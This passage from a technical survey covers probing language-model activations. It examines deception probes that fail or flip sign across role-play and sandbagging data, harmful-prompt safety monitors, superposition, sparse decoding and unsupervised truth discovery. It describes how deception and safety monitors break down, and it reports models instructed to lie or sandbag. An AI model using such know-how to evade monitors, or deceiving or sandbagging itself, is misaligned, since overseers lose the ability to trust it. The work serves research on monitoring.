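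On held-out examples from the training dataset, the average AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91. Over the 30 tests on a different dataset, it was 0.468, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. The five probes trained on role-playing scored far below chance on sandbagging, with AUROCs of 0.157 to 0.273, while the other 25 tests averaged 0.52.

With standard errors of at most 0.016, all five results lie more than ten standard errors below chance. The scores therefore contain information about the label, but with the sign reversed. Multiplying the scores by −1 changes the result of 0.157 to 0.843, which corresponds to a D of 1.4 in the Gaussian model.

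The probe is still not usable as it stands, because the researcher needs labelled examples from the new dataset to know that the sign is wrong, and a reversed probe would fail on the original training data. The reversal also does not prove that the probe detects deception. Role-playing responses are free-form dialogue, while sandbagging responses are multiple-choice answers, and some feature of style or format may correlate with deception in one dataset and honesty in the other. Probes trained on sandbagging reached AUROCs of 0.99 to 1.00 on held-out sandbagging examples even in the smallest model, which also suggests that they relied on an easy cue. Because the small models had not written the responses, the test shows how they represent deceptive text, not their own intention to deceive. The test also does not affect Apollo's results for the 70B model.

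*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) found similar reversals in four Gemma 3 models. The models wrote their own responses to two kinds of prompt, one asking for false answers to factual questions and one for deceptive role-play. A third dataset contained answers that contradicted what the model appeared to believe. AUROC was at least 0.98 when probes were trained and tested on the same dataset, but ranged from 0.147 to 0.874 when they were tested on a different one. Probes trained on the false factual answers had AUROCs on the third dataset of 0.217, 0.215, 0.753 and 0.147, from the smallest model to the largest, so a researcher could not have learned the right sign for one model's probe by testing another model.

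In the two larger models, the failures do not appear to come from the choice of layer. Each probe used the layer that worked best for its training dataset, but using the test dataset's best layer instead brought no improvement on average. Kumar concludes that the models represent different kinds of deception in different directions.

Another of Kumar's results suggests that the probes had learned a correlate of lying. In 29% to 41% of the examples labelled deceptive, the model had given the correct answer despite the instruction to lie. The probes separated both these examples and successful lies from honest examples with AUROCs of at least 0.998. They may have detected an intention to deceive, or just a different instruction in the prompt.

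More varied training data solved a related problem. Probes trained on plain responses did much worse when the model answered in the style of a pirate or a poet, and in the largest model their performance fell to chance. Kumar added four such styles to the training data and tested the probes on four others, where the average AUROC was 0.979 in the 4B model and 0.983 in the 27B model. The information was already linearly extractable, but the original training data had let the probes rely on style.

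### Truth probes in medicine

*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* separates three changes of data that earlier tests had mixed together. Its main probe learned to recognise correct answers from 400 exam questions that a language model had rewritten in textbook style, with one right and one wrong answer each. On 100 other questions in the same style, the average AUROC over four models was 0.775. The changes lowered it by different amounts:

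| Change of data | Average drop in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Other medical specialties | 0.031 |
| Other writing styles (patient, clinical note, colloquial) | 0.095 |
| Another collection of questions, MMLU-medical | 0.12 |
| Another collection of questions, MedMCQA | 0.21 |

The figure for writing style is optimistic because it uses the layer that worked best for each style on the test data. The drop was 0.160 when one layer was chosen using only textbook prose.

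All these drops come from worse ranking, which no threshold can fix. On MedMCQA, AUROC was only 0.561, which in the Gaussian model limits accuracy on balanced data to 0.54 at any threshold. A fixed threshold could also have reduced accuracy, even where the ranking remained good, because in one model the best threshold on the probe's probability scale ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 across the four styles.

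Much of the loss from changes in writing style came from narrow training data, as in Kumar's experiment. A probe trained on all four styles regained an average of 0.061 AUROC on the three that were unfamiliar to the original probe. The loss on MedMCQA is harder to explain. Rewriting 100 of its questions to look like the training questions, with the answers unchanged, made no difference to AUROC, which was 0.559. The study's tentative explanation, reached by elimination, is the way MedMCQA's wrong answers were constructed.

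When the language model rewrote the answers as well, the original probe reached 0.727 and a new one trained on the rewritten items reached 0.766. The study cites the second figure as evidence that a probe works on MedMCQA if trained on it. But the rewriting had already removed most of the loss, so the figure is weak evidence about the original items. A probe trained on the original items provides better evidence that they contain extractable information. Its AUROC on MMLU-medical was 0.670, about the same as that of a probe trained on the first collection. It reached only 0.607 on the first collection, so the two probes had probably learned partly different directions.

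## When is the information there but not readable along one direction?

A new threshold or more varied training data can fix a linear probe only if some direction separates the classes, and there may be no such direction. The network may encode the classes nonlinearly, for example by placing one class in the middle of an axis and the other at both ends. Or each feature may have its own direction, but so many features share the space that they interfere with one another's scores.

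### Two features on one axis

BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, set a puzzle about a small network that recognises eight properties of a short text, such as whether it mentions food, names a country or contains a question. A ready-made encoder turns the text into 384 numbers, and a five-layer network turns these into eight yes/no predictions, each more than 95% accurate. In one hidden layer with 64 numbers, a linear probe can read seven of the properties, each along a single direction. The task was to identify the eighth property and work out how the layer encodes it.

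One solver trained a linear probe and a small neural network for each property. For seven properties, both had an AUROC of at least 0.995. For countries, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.487 and the neural network had one of 0.987.

The solver then checked whether the country label was just a combination of two other labels, in which case the layer would not have to represent it separately. None of the 63 combinations tested (AND, OR and XOR for every pair of the other properties) matched the label in more than 51.2% of texts. Assigning each activation to the nearer class mean was 49.5% accurate. Activation length predicted the label better, with an AUROC of 0.79, because texts that name a country had shorter activations on average. So distance from the centre carried information about the label, though perhaps not equally in every direction.

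A quadratic probe, which also uses squares and products of its inputs, reached an AUROC of 0.973 on the eight directions with the most variance. Its coefficients had one dominant axis, and the squared score on that axis alone reached 0.944. This axis had a cosine of 0.87 with the linear probe for food. When the solver squared the projection on the food probe's direction, the AUROC for countries was 0.976, as good as the full quadratic probe.

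The layer therefore stores both properties on one axis. The sign of the projection indicates food, and a projection close to zero indicates a country. The two properties were unrelated in the data, where each of the four combinations made up about a quarter of the 1,500 texts. A simplified version places the combinations at four points:

| Food | Country | Position on the axis | Squared position |
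|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | −3 | 9 |
| No | Yes | −1 | 1 |
| Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Yes | No | 3 | 9 |

Texts with and without a country both have an average position of 0, so the difference in means is zero, as it is for the XOR labels. More data cannot improve a linear probe here. After the positions are squared, any threshold between 1 and 9 separates the classes perfectly.

### Reading the shape of a quadratic code

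The solver's method works for other quadratic codes too. The probe's score is

s(x) = xᵀAx + wᵀx + b

where A is a symmetric matrix. To fit it, one adds every square xᵢ² and every product xᵢxⱼ to the activation and trains an ordinary logistic regression on the longer list. The coefficient of xᵢ² goes on the diagonal of A, and half the coefficient of xᵢxⱼ goes in each of the two matching places off the diagonal. Diagonalising A then gives eigenvectors qᵢ and eigenvalues λᵢ, with

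xᵀAx = λ₁(q₁ᵀx)² + λ₂(q₂ᵀx)² + …

Each eigenvector is an axis. A positive eigenvalue means that distance along this axis counts towards "yes", and a negative one means that it counts against. The eigenvalues together describe the boundary between the classes:

- If they all have the same sign, the boundary is a closed ellipsoid with one class inside it.
- If some are positive and some negative, the boundary is open, like a saddle or a hyperboloid.
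- If one is much larger in size than the rest, the boundary is close to a pair of parallel planes with one class between them.

In the puzzle, seven of the eight eigenvalues were negative. The largest in magnitude was −8.47, more than three times the magnitude of the next, so the texts that name a country lie roughly between two parallel planes.

The linear term moves the centre from which the probe measures distance. If this term contributes c(qᵀx) along an axis q with eigenvalue λ, completing the square puts the centre at −c/(2λ) along that axis instead of at zero.

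The eigenvalues also depend on the scale of the activations, so an axis with a large eigenvalue may contribute little to the score if the activations hardly vary along it. It is safer to compare the eigenvalues after multiplying each by the variance along its axis, and then to test the leading axis alone, as the solver did.

If the two classes are Gaussian with covariances Σ₁ and Σ₀, the best possible classifier is a quadratic probe with A = ½(Σ₀⁻¹ − Σ₁⁻¹). If the covariances are equal, A is zero and the probe reduces to the linear Fisher discriminant. Otherwise, the probe can use the difference in spread to distinguish the classes, even when their means are the same.

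However, a difference in spread alone is a fairly weak signal. If both classes have the same centre and one has r times the standard deviation of the other along a single axis, the AUROC of the squared score is (2/π)·arctan(r). This gives 0.80 for r = 3 and 0.94 for r = 10. Reaching the puzzle's 0.976 would require a ratio of about 26, because the wider class still peaks in the middle, where it overlaps with the narrower one. The puzzle's code probably works better because no texts without a country fall in the middle of the axis.

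The main practical obstacle to using quadratic probes is their size. A full quadratic probe on activations of 4,096 numbers has about 8.4 million weights. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) tried such probes on three small models. With 512 numbers per activation, training took 44 minutes, and with 768 it exceeded the study's computing budget. A linear probe was at least as accurate in all three models at detecting whether a word is singular or plural.

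Reducing the activation to its leading principal components makes the probe much smaller. With eight components, as in the puzzle, it has only 45 weights. But the reduction discards directions with little variance, which can carry useful features. In the puzzle, using twelve components instead of eight raised the AUROC from 0.973 to 0.99.

### Predicting success before the model answers

The puzzle network is much smaller than a language model, and its odd code is no evidence of how common such codes are. The success-prediction probes on GPT-OSS-20B in *LLMs Encode Their Failures* are more relevant. The neural network's clear advantage on maths problems at the high reasoning setting did not appear at the other two:

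| Reasoning setting | Problems solved | AUROC, linear probe | AUROC, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 |

The study concludes that longer reasoning leaves the information about success in the activations but makes it less linearly separable. The results at the high setting support this, but those at the medium setting do not. In the nine maths comparisons, which include three other models, the neural network scored higher than the linear probe in three, the same in one and lower in five. On programming problems it scored lower in all six comparisons, and for one model it scored 0.56 against the linear probe's 0.91. A neural network can closely imitate a linear probe, so a gap that large must come from how the network was trained.

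The result at the high setting may also be partly due to chance. It averages the AUROC over three problem sets, and one of them, AIME-2025, has only 30 problems, so a few failures could change the average noticeably. When the researchers predicted the share of successful attempts on another set of competition problems, the linear probe did better at the high setting. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.40 with the true shares, compared with 0.11 for the neural network.

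Some of the linear probe's decline probably comes from information missing from the activations, rather than from how they encode it. The model had not yet written anything, so the activations contained only information about the prompt. Longer reasoning involves many more random word choices, which the prompt does not determine. The same activations predicted the problems' difficulty for human students with a rank correlation of at least 0.83 at every setting, and the linear probe beat the neural network at this prediction each time.

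### Polynomial probes for safety monitoring

Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, tested nonlinear probes on far more data. They trained probes to recognise harmful prompts from the average activation over all the prompt's tokens. Their polynomial probe adds terms up to the fifth power:

s(x) = b + wᵀx + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ(uₖᵣᵀx)ᵏ, with k from 2 to 5 and r from 1 to 64

For k = 2, this has the same form as the diagonalised quadratic probe, but it learns only 64 axes, which don't have to be perpendicular. For activations with 4,096 numbers, each power needs about 262,000 weights, compared with 8.4 million for a full quadratic term.

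Oldfield and colleagues fit the linear part first, then freeze it and fit the squares, and so on through the higher powers, so each new term corrects the score of the simpler probe. A monitor can then compute the higher powers only for prompts where the linear part doesn't give a confident answer. On Gemma-3-27B, this often matched the full polynomial's performance with only slightly more compute than the linear probe.

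The data came from WildGuardMix, a collection of 86,800 training prompts and 1,700 test prompts, many of them written to deceive a safety filter. The validation figures below come from a held-out part of the training collection. F1 is in percent:

| Model | Linear, validation | Polynomial, validation | Linear, test | Polynomial, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 97.83 | 98.34 | 88.03 | 88.86 |
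| Qwen3-30B | 95.77 | 97.62 | 85.53 | 85.57 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 97.37 | 98.13 | 86.70 | 88.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95.10 | 97.18 | 83.24 | 84.48 |

The polynomial improved the test score by 0.04 to 1.35 points. Every probe scored 9 to 13 points lower on the test prompts than on the validation prompts, so the difference between the two sets of prompts lowered scores far more than the restriction to a linear score did. For Qwen3-30B, the polynomial gained almost two points on the validation prompts and almost nothing on the test prompts, which suggests that the extra terms fitted patterns specific to the training collection.

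Gains for some prompts can be larger than the average. Oldfield and colleagues report improvements of up to 10% over the linear probe for particular categories of harm in some models, although the largest gain among many categories tends to be an overestimate. They did not test small training sets, where they expect the polynomial to need stronger regularisation.

### Many features in one space

A linear probe can also have trouble when every feature has a direction of its own. According to the linear representation hypothesis, an activation is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly the feature is active. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, at most 4,096 directions can be exactly at right angles to each other, but far more can be almost at right angles. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed that networks use such almost perpendicular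 directions to represent more features than they have dimensions, and called this superposition.

"Toy Models of Superposition" demonstrated superposition in small networks that had to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were often active, the network kept only the two most important ones and placed them at right angles. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon. Rare features seldom occur together, so they can share space with little interference.

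The cost is interference. Let a₁, …, a_m be feature directions of length 1 and z₁, …, z_m the strengths of the features in one text, so that the activation is x = z₁a₁ + … + z_m a_m. The score along feature i's own direction is

aᵢᵀx = zᵢ + Σ zⱼ(aᵢᵀaⱼ), summed over all other features j

If the directions are random, each product aᵢᵀaⱼ has mean 0 and variance 1/d. With k other features active at strength 1, the variances add up to k/d, so the interference has a standard deviation of about √(k/d). For k = 100 and d = 4,096, that is 0.16. If a probe has to tell texts where feature i has strength s from equally many texts where it is absent, the Gaussian model gives:

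| Strength s | Separation D | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4 | 0.999 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 0.25 | 1.6 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.67 |

A feature as strong as the others is almost perfectly readable, but one a tenth as strong is barely readable. The weak feature's direction can still be very stable across estimates. With a million labelled texts, two separate estimates of the mean difference would have a cosine of about 0.96, but the accuracy would remain 0.63.

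A different set of weights can sometimes avoid the interference. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) distinguish a feature's representation vector, which the network adds to the activation, from its probe vector, which is used to read the feature and can point in a different direction. Even if "cat" and "happy" have overlapping representation vectors, a probe for "cat" is unaffected by "happy" if it is at right angles to the "happy" vector. Every feature has a probe that avoids interference from all the others if the representation vectors are linearly independent, which is possible only when there are no more features than dimensions.

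The Fisher discriminant moves towards these probes automatically, because the within-class covariance includes interference from other features. But if there are far more features than dimensions and all are equally common, the interference is about equal in every direction. The covariance is then close to a multiple of the identity matrix, and the discriminant is just the feature's own direction. The gain from reweighting therefore depends on whether a few common features cause most of the interference.

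Features can be easy to tell apart even when their representation vectors point in very similar directions. Garg and colleagues construct a code in which all the representation vectors share a large component, and all the probe vectors share another that is nearly at right angles to the first. The representation vectors can then have a cosine of 0.9 with each other and only 0.1 with their own probes, but the probes still read every feature with little error.

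### Linear separability and ε-linear representation

"Linearly represented" can refer to conditions of very different strength. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, define two of them for a feature f(x) that is 1 when present and 0 when absent. The feature is linearly separable if some vector r gives every input with the feature a higher score than every input without it. It is ε-linearly represented if, for every input,

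|rᵀa(x) − f(x)| < ε

where a(x) is the activation and the score may include a constant. With ε = 0.1, every score lies within 0.1 of the correct value. Separability allows the gap between the classes to be arbitrarily small compared with the spread within them.

The difference matters when a later layer combines features. Suppose the layer has to detect texts that have both of two features by adding their scores and applying a threshold. With ε = 0.1, the sum is above 1.8 when both features are present and below 1.2 when only one is, so a threshold of 1.5 works. If the scores instead range from 0 to 0.499 when a feature is absent and from 0.501 to 1 when it is present, each feature is still perfectly separable, but the sum can be 1.002 with both present and 1.499 with only one, so no threshold works. Hänni and colleagues prove that for some separable features, no single layer of a standard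 network can make the combination linearly separable.

Neither condition allows exceptions, so a high AUROC on a sample of texts does not establish either of them. In superposition, interference is much larger in the worst case than in a typical one. In the example with 100 active features, it is typically about 0.16. But if the network stores a million features in random directions, some set of 100 will all overlap with feature i in the same direction. A text that combined them would add about 6 to feature i's score, which is about six times what the feature itself would add.

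Garg and colleagues work out how many dimensions a network needs to exclude such cases. A linear readout needs at least on the order of (k²/log k)·log(m/k) dimensions to read each of m features to within ε whenever at most k are active, and on the order of k² log m dimensions are enough. For a nonlinear method, on the order of k·log(m/k) dimensions are enough to recover the features exactly. The lower bound for linear readouts also applies to yes/no classification, and adding a bias and an activation function to each probe makes little difference.

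*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) calculates that recovering a million features with 100 active requires about 920 dimensions for a nonlinear method and 20,000 for a linear one. A typical width of 4,096 lies between the two. The calculation sets the unknown constants in the formulas to 1, so the figures show how the requirements grow but are not precise limits. They also apply to reading all the features in all combinations, whereas one probe for one strong feature can work almost perfectly at a width of 4,096, as the calculation with random directions shows.

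Even typical interference causes problems when someone reads all the features at once. A strong feature with D = 6.4 gives a false alarm in about 0.07% of the texts that lack it. With a million features, that is nearly 700 false alarms per text, compared with 100 active features.

### When sparse decoding could do better

A linear probe treats the other features as noise, but their contributions are not random once one knows which features are active. Sparse decoding estimates all the features at once, by looking for a list of strengths h that minimises

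½‖x − Wh‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The columns of the matrix W, known as the dictionary, are the feature directions. The first term requires the features to add up to the activation. The second term is a constant λ times the sum of the strengths' absolute values, and it favours explanations with few active features. Once the method has identified the other features, their interference no longer affects its estimate of feature i.

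Suppose the decomposition removes a share f of the interference variance and leaves feature i untouched. The separation for a feature of strength s becomes s·√(d/(k(1 − f))). A rough decomposition therefore helps little. For the feature of strength 0.1, removing half the variance raises accuracy only from 0.63 to 0.67, while removing 90% raises it to 0.84.

The penalty also suppresses weak features. If the feature directions are at right angles, it sets every strength below λ to zero, so a feature of strength 0.1 is lost whenever λ is above 0.1. Lowering λ keeps more weak features but also admits more false ones. Sparse decoding is therefore most promising when few features are active, other noise is small and the dictionary is accurate.

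The last condition is the hardest to meet. The guarantees for nonlinear recovery assume a known dictionary, an assumption that *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) calls unrealistic for neural networks. Researchers have to learn the dictionary from the same activations they want to decode.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues measured how much this reduces accuracy on artificial data. The label was whether the first feature had a strength above 0.5, and the test data contained combinations of features that never occurred together in training. A linear probe can fail here because it may have relied on another feature that usually accompanied the first. With the true dictionary, sparse decoding was about 97% accurate on the new combinations for every number of features from 50 to 10,000. With a dictionary learned by a classical method, sparse decoding reached about 92% with up to 500 features,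 while the linear probe reached 83%. With more features, the learned dictionary became inaccurate and the linear probe did better.

### Probes on sparse autoencoders

Most work on language models uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns, without labels, to rebuild each activation from a few of its thousands of learned directions. It is faster than sparse decoding because its encoder estimates the features in a single step instead of solving a new optimisation problem for each activation. A probe can then take the estimated features as input, which might make the information easier to extract.

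Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes/no tasks with Gemma-2-9B and repeated the main tests on Llama-3.1-8B. For each task, they trained a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 autoencoder features whose averages differed most between the classes. Their baselines were five kinds of classifier trained on the original activations. They asked whether adding the autoencoder probes as options alongside the baselines, then choosing the best method on validation data, would improve results.

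With enough balanced data, an autoencoder probe was chosen in 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test AUROC fell slightly. Adding these probes also did not help on average when training data was scarce or classes were rare. An autoencoder probe did worse on average than logistic regression on the activations, both when labels were randomly flipped and when the data came from a different source.

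A feature can fail on new data. In a task to detect the phrase "living room", a single autoencoder feature had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French translations, because it did not respond to the French phrase at all. The feature had looked like one for a concept, but it depended on the language.

The choice of baseline can make autoencoder probes look better than they are. When both used only the last token, autoencoder probes beat the baselines in 2.2% of tasks. This rose to 19.6% when the autoencoder probes used each feature's highest value over all tokens, but the baselines still used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues added a baseline that learns which tokens to weight most heavily, the share fell to 8.7%.

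Gallifant and colleagues had reported better results for autoencoder probes, also compared with a last-token baseline. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) warns against attributing the disagreement to this difference alone, because the studies also chose features differently and used different classifiers.

Autoencoder probes did have an advantage on some mislabelled data. In a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, the majority vote of three language models differed from the label for a quarter of the sentences sampled. On these sentences, a single autoencoder feature matched the majority vote more often than logistic regression did, although the two were about equally accurate overall.

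Barin-Pacela and colleagues attribute the poor results to the autoencoders learning the wrong directions. On their artificial data, replacing the encoder with exact sparse decoding made little difference when the decoding still used the autoencoder's dictionary. On eight text-classification tasks with Gemma-2-2B, sparse decoding with a separately learned dictionary of 16,384 directions averaged 95.79%, compared with 95.62% for a linear probe on the activations and 94.63% for a probe on a sparse autoencoder.

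Sparse decoding beat the linear probe on six of the eight tasks, but the average gain was only 0.17 points. These tasks leave little room for improvement, and their test texts resemble the training texts. Sparse decoding should help most with new combinations of known features, but Barin-Pacela and colleagues report that no public benchmark tests this with natural text.

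## Can spectral methods find a weak direction without labels?

Labelling a million messages costs much more than running a model on them. Spectral methods need no labels, because they use the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of a matrix computed from the activations, usually their covariance. They can find the direction between two classes if the gap between the classes makes the activations vary noticeably more along that direction. When the signal is weak, they need far more examples than an estimate from labelled data does. If some other property causes more variation, the leading eigenvector will reflect that property instead, however large the sample.

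### Principal components and the spiked model

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which a set of activations varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and so on. These directions, the principal components, are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its direction.

In the two-class Gaussian model, let the noise have variance 1 in every direction, so that the class means lie a distance D apart. Measured from the overall mean, each activation is its noise plus a shift of D/2 towards one class or the other. The shift has a variance of D²/4, so the covariance of all the messages together is

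Σ = I + (D²/4)uuᵀ

where u is the direction between the means. The variance is 1 + D²/4 along u and 1 in every direction at right angles to it. This is a spiked covariance model, which *Detecting Spectral Breaks in Spiked Covariance Models* (2024) describes as a low-dimensional signal covariance plus noise of equal variance in all directions.

With unlimited data, the leading component would be u, however small D was. In a finite sample, some noise directions vary more than others by chance. For n examples of pure noise in d dimensions, the sample eigenvalues spread from about (1 − √(d/n))² to (1 + √(d/n))², although every true variance is 1. With d = 4,096 and n = 100,000, they range from about 0.64 to 1.45. PCA picks the direction with the largest sample variance, so when the signal is weak, it may pick one of the thousands of noise directions instead of u.

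### The detection threshold

*High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) gives the exact result when d and n are both large. The leading component has a non-zero cosine with u only if the largest true eigenvalue exceeds 1 + √(d/n). This is the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché threshold, named after three mathematicians. In the two-class model, the largest true eigenvalue is 1 + D²/4, so the condition is

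D² > 4√(d/n), or equivalently n > 16d/D⁴

Below the threshold, the leading component ends up at right angles to the signal, as *Sparse PCA* (2024) notes. Above it, write n* for the threshold sample size 16d/D⁴. The published formula for the squared cosine then simplifies to

cos² = (1 − n*/n) · D²/(D² + 4d/n)

The second factor is the squared cosine of the mean difference computed with labels. The first factor is therefore the cost of not having labels. For d = 4,096 and D = 1, n* is 65,536, and the formulas give:

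| Messages (n) | Cosine without labels | Cosine with labels | Accuracy without labels | Accuracy with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 100,000 | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| 200,000 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.69 |

For D = 0.5, n* is 1,048,576. A million unlabelled messages is just below that threshold, so the formula gives a cosine of 0, whereas a million labelled messages would give 0.97. In a real sample the change is gradual, so the component would overlap slightly with u, but too little to be useful. Halving D multiplies n* by 16, but it multiplies the number of labelled examples needed for a given cosine by only 4. Unlabelled data is therefore a good substitute for labels only when the classes are far apart.

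The direction is harder to find when one class is rare. If a share π of the messages are complaints, the spike is π(1 − π)D² instead of D²/4. With D = 3, PCA needs about 810 messages to pass the threshold if half are complaints, but about 516,000 if 1% are.

PCA does not determine the sign of a component. Even if a component matches the direction perfectly, the researcher needs a few labelled examples to tell which end of the axis holds the complaints.

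### Added spike, true eigenvalue and sample eigenvalue

The threshold can be stated for three quantities, and some applied papers confuse them. For D = 1 and n = 100,000, they are:

| Quantity | Value | Must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Added spike, D²/4 | 0.250 | √(d/n) = 0.202 |
| Largest true eigenvalue, 1 + D²/4 | 1.250 | 1 + √(d/n) = 1.202 |
| Largest sample eigenvalue | 1.455 | (1 + √(d/n))² = 1.446 |

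The sample eigenvalue is larger than the true one because noise adds to the variance along the estimated direction. *Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis* (2009) derives the condition in the last row, which is the only one a researcher can check directly on the data.

In *EigenTrack*, a paper on detecting false statements by language models, Ettori, Darabi and colleagues (2025) compare the added spike with 1 + √(d/n) and call this equivalent to comparing the true eigenvalue with (1 + √(d/n))². The two conditions are not equivalent, and both are too strict. In the example, the first would require a D of at least 2.19 and the second at least 1.34, while the correct minimum is 0.90.

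Wang, Wu and Fan (2024) separately confirm the correct version of the threshold in *Nonlinear spiked covariance matrices and signal propagation in deep neural networks*, using a signal-plus-noise model that covers Gaussian classes. In their units, PCA can detect the signal only if its strength θ exceeds (n/d)^(1/4). For two equally common classes, θ² = nD²/(4d), so the condition is again D² > 4√(d/n). They also prove that, in a network with random weights, neither the number of visible spikes nor their alignment with the class labels can increase with depth. If a layer makes a class easier for PCA to find, this must therefore be a result of training.

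### When another property varies more

The spiked model assumes that the noise is equal in every direction, but in real activations it is not. In the earlier two-direction example, the noise variances are 25 and 0.01, and the class difference adds only 0.25 and 0.01 to them. The leading component therefore points along the noisier direction at any sample size. Accuracy along it is 0.54, compared with 0.84 for the Fisher discriminant.

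Contrast-consistent search (CCS) was an early attempt to get around this problem. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced it to find out from a model's activations whether statements are true, without relying on human labels. The method completes each question with both "Yes" and "No" and records an activation for each version. It then subtracts the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" versions and does the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. Finally, it trains a linear probe to minimise

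(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

where p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities that the probe assigns to the two versions being true. The first term requires them to add up to one, and the second rewards confident answers.

The same paper introduced a simpler spectral version, which subtracts one activation in each pair from the other and takes the leading principal component of the differences. Subtraction removes much of what the two activations share, such as the topic and length of the question, so truth accounts for more of the variation that remains. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that this method is about 97–98% as effective as CCS.

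Farquhar and colleagues then showed how easily these methods can pick up a different property. On activations from Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, PCA, CCS and a clustering method all did well at classifying IMDb film reviews as positive or negative. When they added either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of each prompt, the methods' accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%. PCA and the clustering method separated "Banana" from "Shed" instead, and so did many of the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights. Plots of the three leading components still showed both distinctions, but the words formed the more prominent groups.

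Requiring the probabilities to add up to one does little to stop CCS from finding a property other than truth. Farquhar and colleagues proved that for any yes/no property of the questions, some probe predicts that property and has the lowest possible CCS loss. This probe outputs 1 for the "Yes" version and 0 for the "No" version when the property holds, and the reverse when it doesn't. The proof doesn't show that a linear probe can compute these outputs or that training would find such a probe, but it does show that a low loss doesn't guarantee that a probe tracks truth.

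### How a shared word survives subtraction

Both versions of a prompt end in the same random word, but subtracting one activation from the other doesn't remove the word's effect. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*. The network can represent a combination of features, such as "positive" together with "Banana", along its own direction, and the difference between the two activations then depends on the random word.

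Suppose that, along one direction, the "positive" version exceeds the "negative" one by 5 when the prompt ends in "Banana" and by 3 when it ends in "Shed". Subtracting the overall average of 4 leaves +1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed". The differences now separate perfectly into two classes according to the random word, and PCA will find this split if its direction has more variance than the sentiment direction.

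Laurito and colleagues fix this with cluster normalisation. They average the two activations in each pair, group the pairs by these averages, and normalise each group separately. In the example, the method subtracts 5 from the "Banana" differences and 3 from the "Shed" differences, which completely removes the word's effect. The sentiment signal should remain, because averaging the two versions is meant to cancel the feature that encodes whether the added label is right. If the averages still contain information about that feature, the clustering may remove part of the signal.

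They tested the repair on Mistral-7B in two of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments. The second inserts the opinion of a fictional expert, Alice, who likes or dislikes the film at random. Logistic regression with labels provides the upper limit:

| Method | Accuracy with random words | Accuracy with Alice's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| PCA on pair differences | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| PCA after cluster normalisation | 0.81 | 0.69 |
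| CCS | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| CCS after cluster normalisation | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Logistic regression with labels | 0.94 | 0.85 |

The linear probe trained with labels could still extract sentiment when PCA did no better than guessing. With random words, cluster normalisation made up much of this difference, but with Alice's opinion it helped only CCS. Laurito and colleagues normalised the test data in the ordinary way, without clusters, so the improvement comes from a better direction.

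Cluster normalisation did not help when the wording of the whole prompt changed, because every prompt in a test had the same wording and there were no groups to normalise separately. On a collection of true and false claims, PCA was 66% accurate with a plain prompt and 79% accurate with one that asked for a literal reading, with or without cluster normalisation. Laurito and colleagues also found weaker distractions than the earlier study had reported, and could not reproduce one of its other experiments on any of three models.

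### Using pairs to estimate the noise

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, investigated why CCS works when it does. On five datasets, with activations from the answer word in Llama-2-7B, training with only the confidence term gave 81% to 100% accuracy, while training with only the consistency term, the original motivation for the method, gave 60% to 70%. The confidence term favours directions along which activations are large, which pulls the probe towards the leading principal components. CCS therefore shares much of PCA's dependence on variance.

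Schouten and Bloem propose a relative criterion instead. Adding the centred activations of a pair, x⁺ + x⁻, cancels any feature with opposite values in the two and keeps everything they share. A good direction is one along which this sum has little variance compared with the activations themselves. Solving an eigenproblem finds such directions without random starting weights. The calculation resembles the Fisher discriminant, but uses the variation shared by each pair in place of the scatter within a labelled class.

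The gain depends on where in the text the activation comes from. The next table compares the answer word with the full stop after it:

| Dataset | PCA, answer word | PCA, full stop | Relative criterion, full stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100% | 56% | 93–94% |
| Statements about cities | 99% | 51% | 99% |
| Amazon reviews | 94% | 53% | 93% |

On IMDb reviews and a set of translations, PCA did as well at the full stop as at the answer word. In the three datasets above, the classes remained separable at the full stop, but truth or sentiment was evidently no longer the leading component of the differences. CCS still reached median accuracies of 92% to 98% there, so its consistency term does help when the feature is less prominent.

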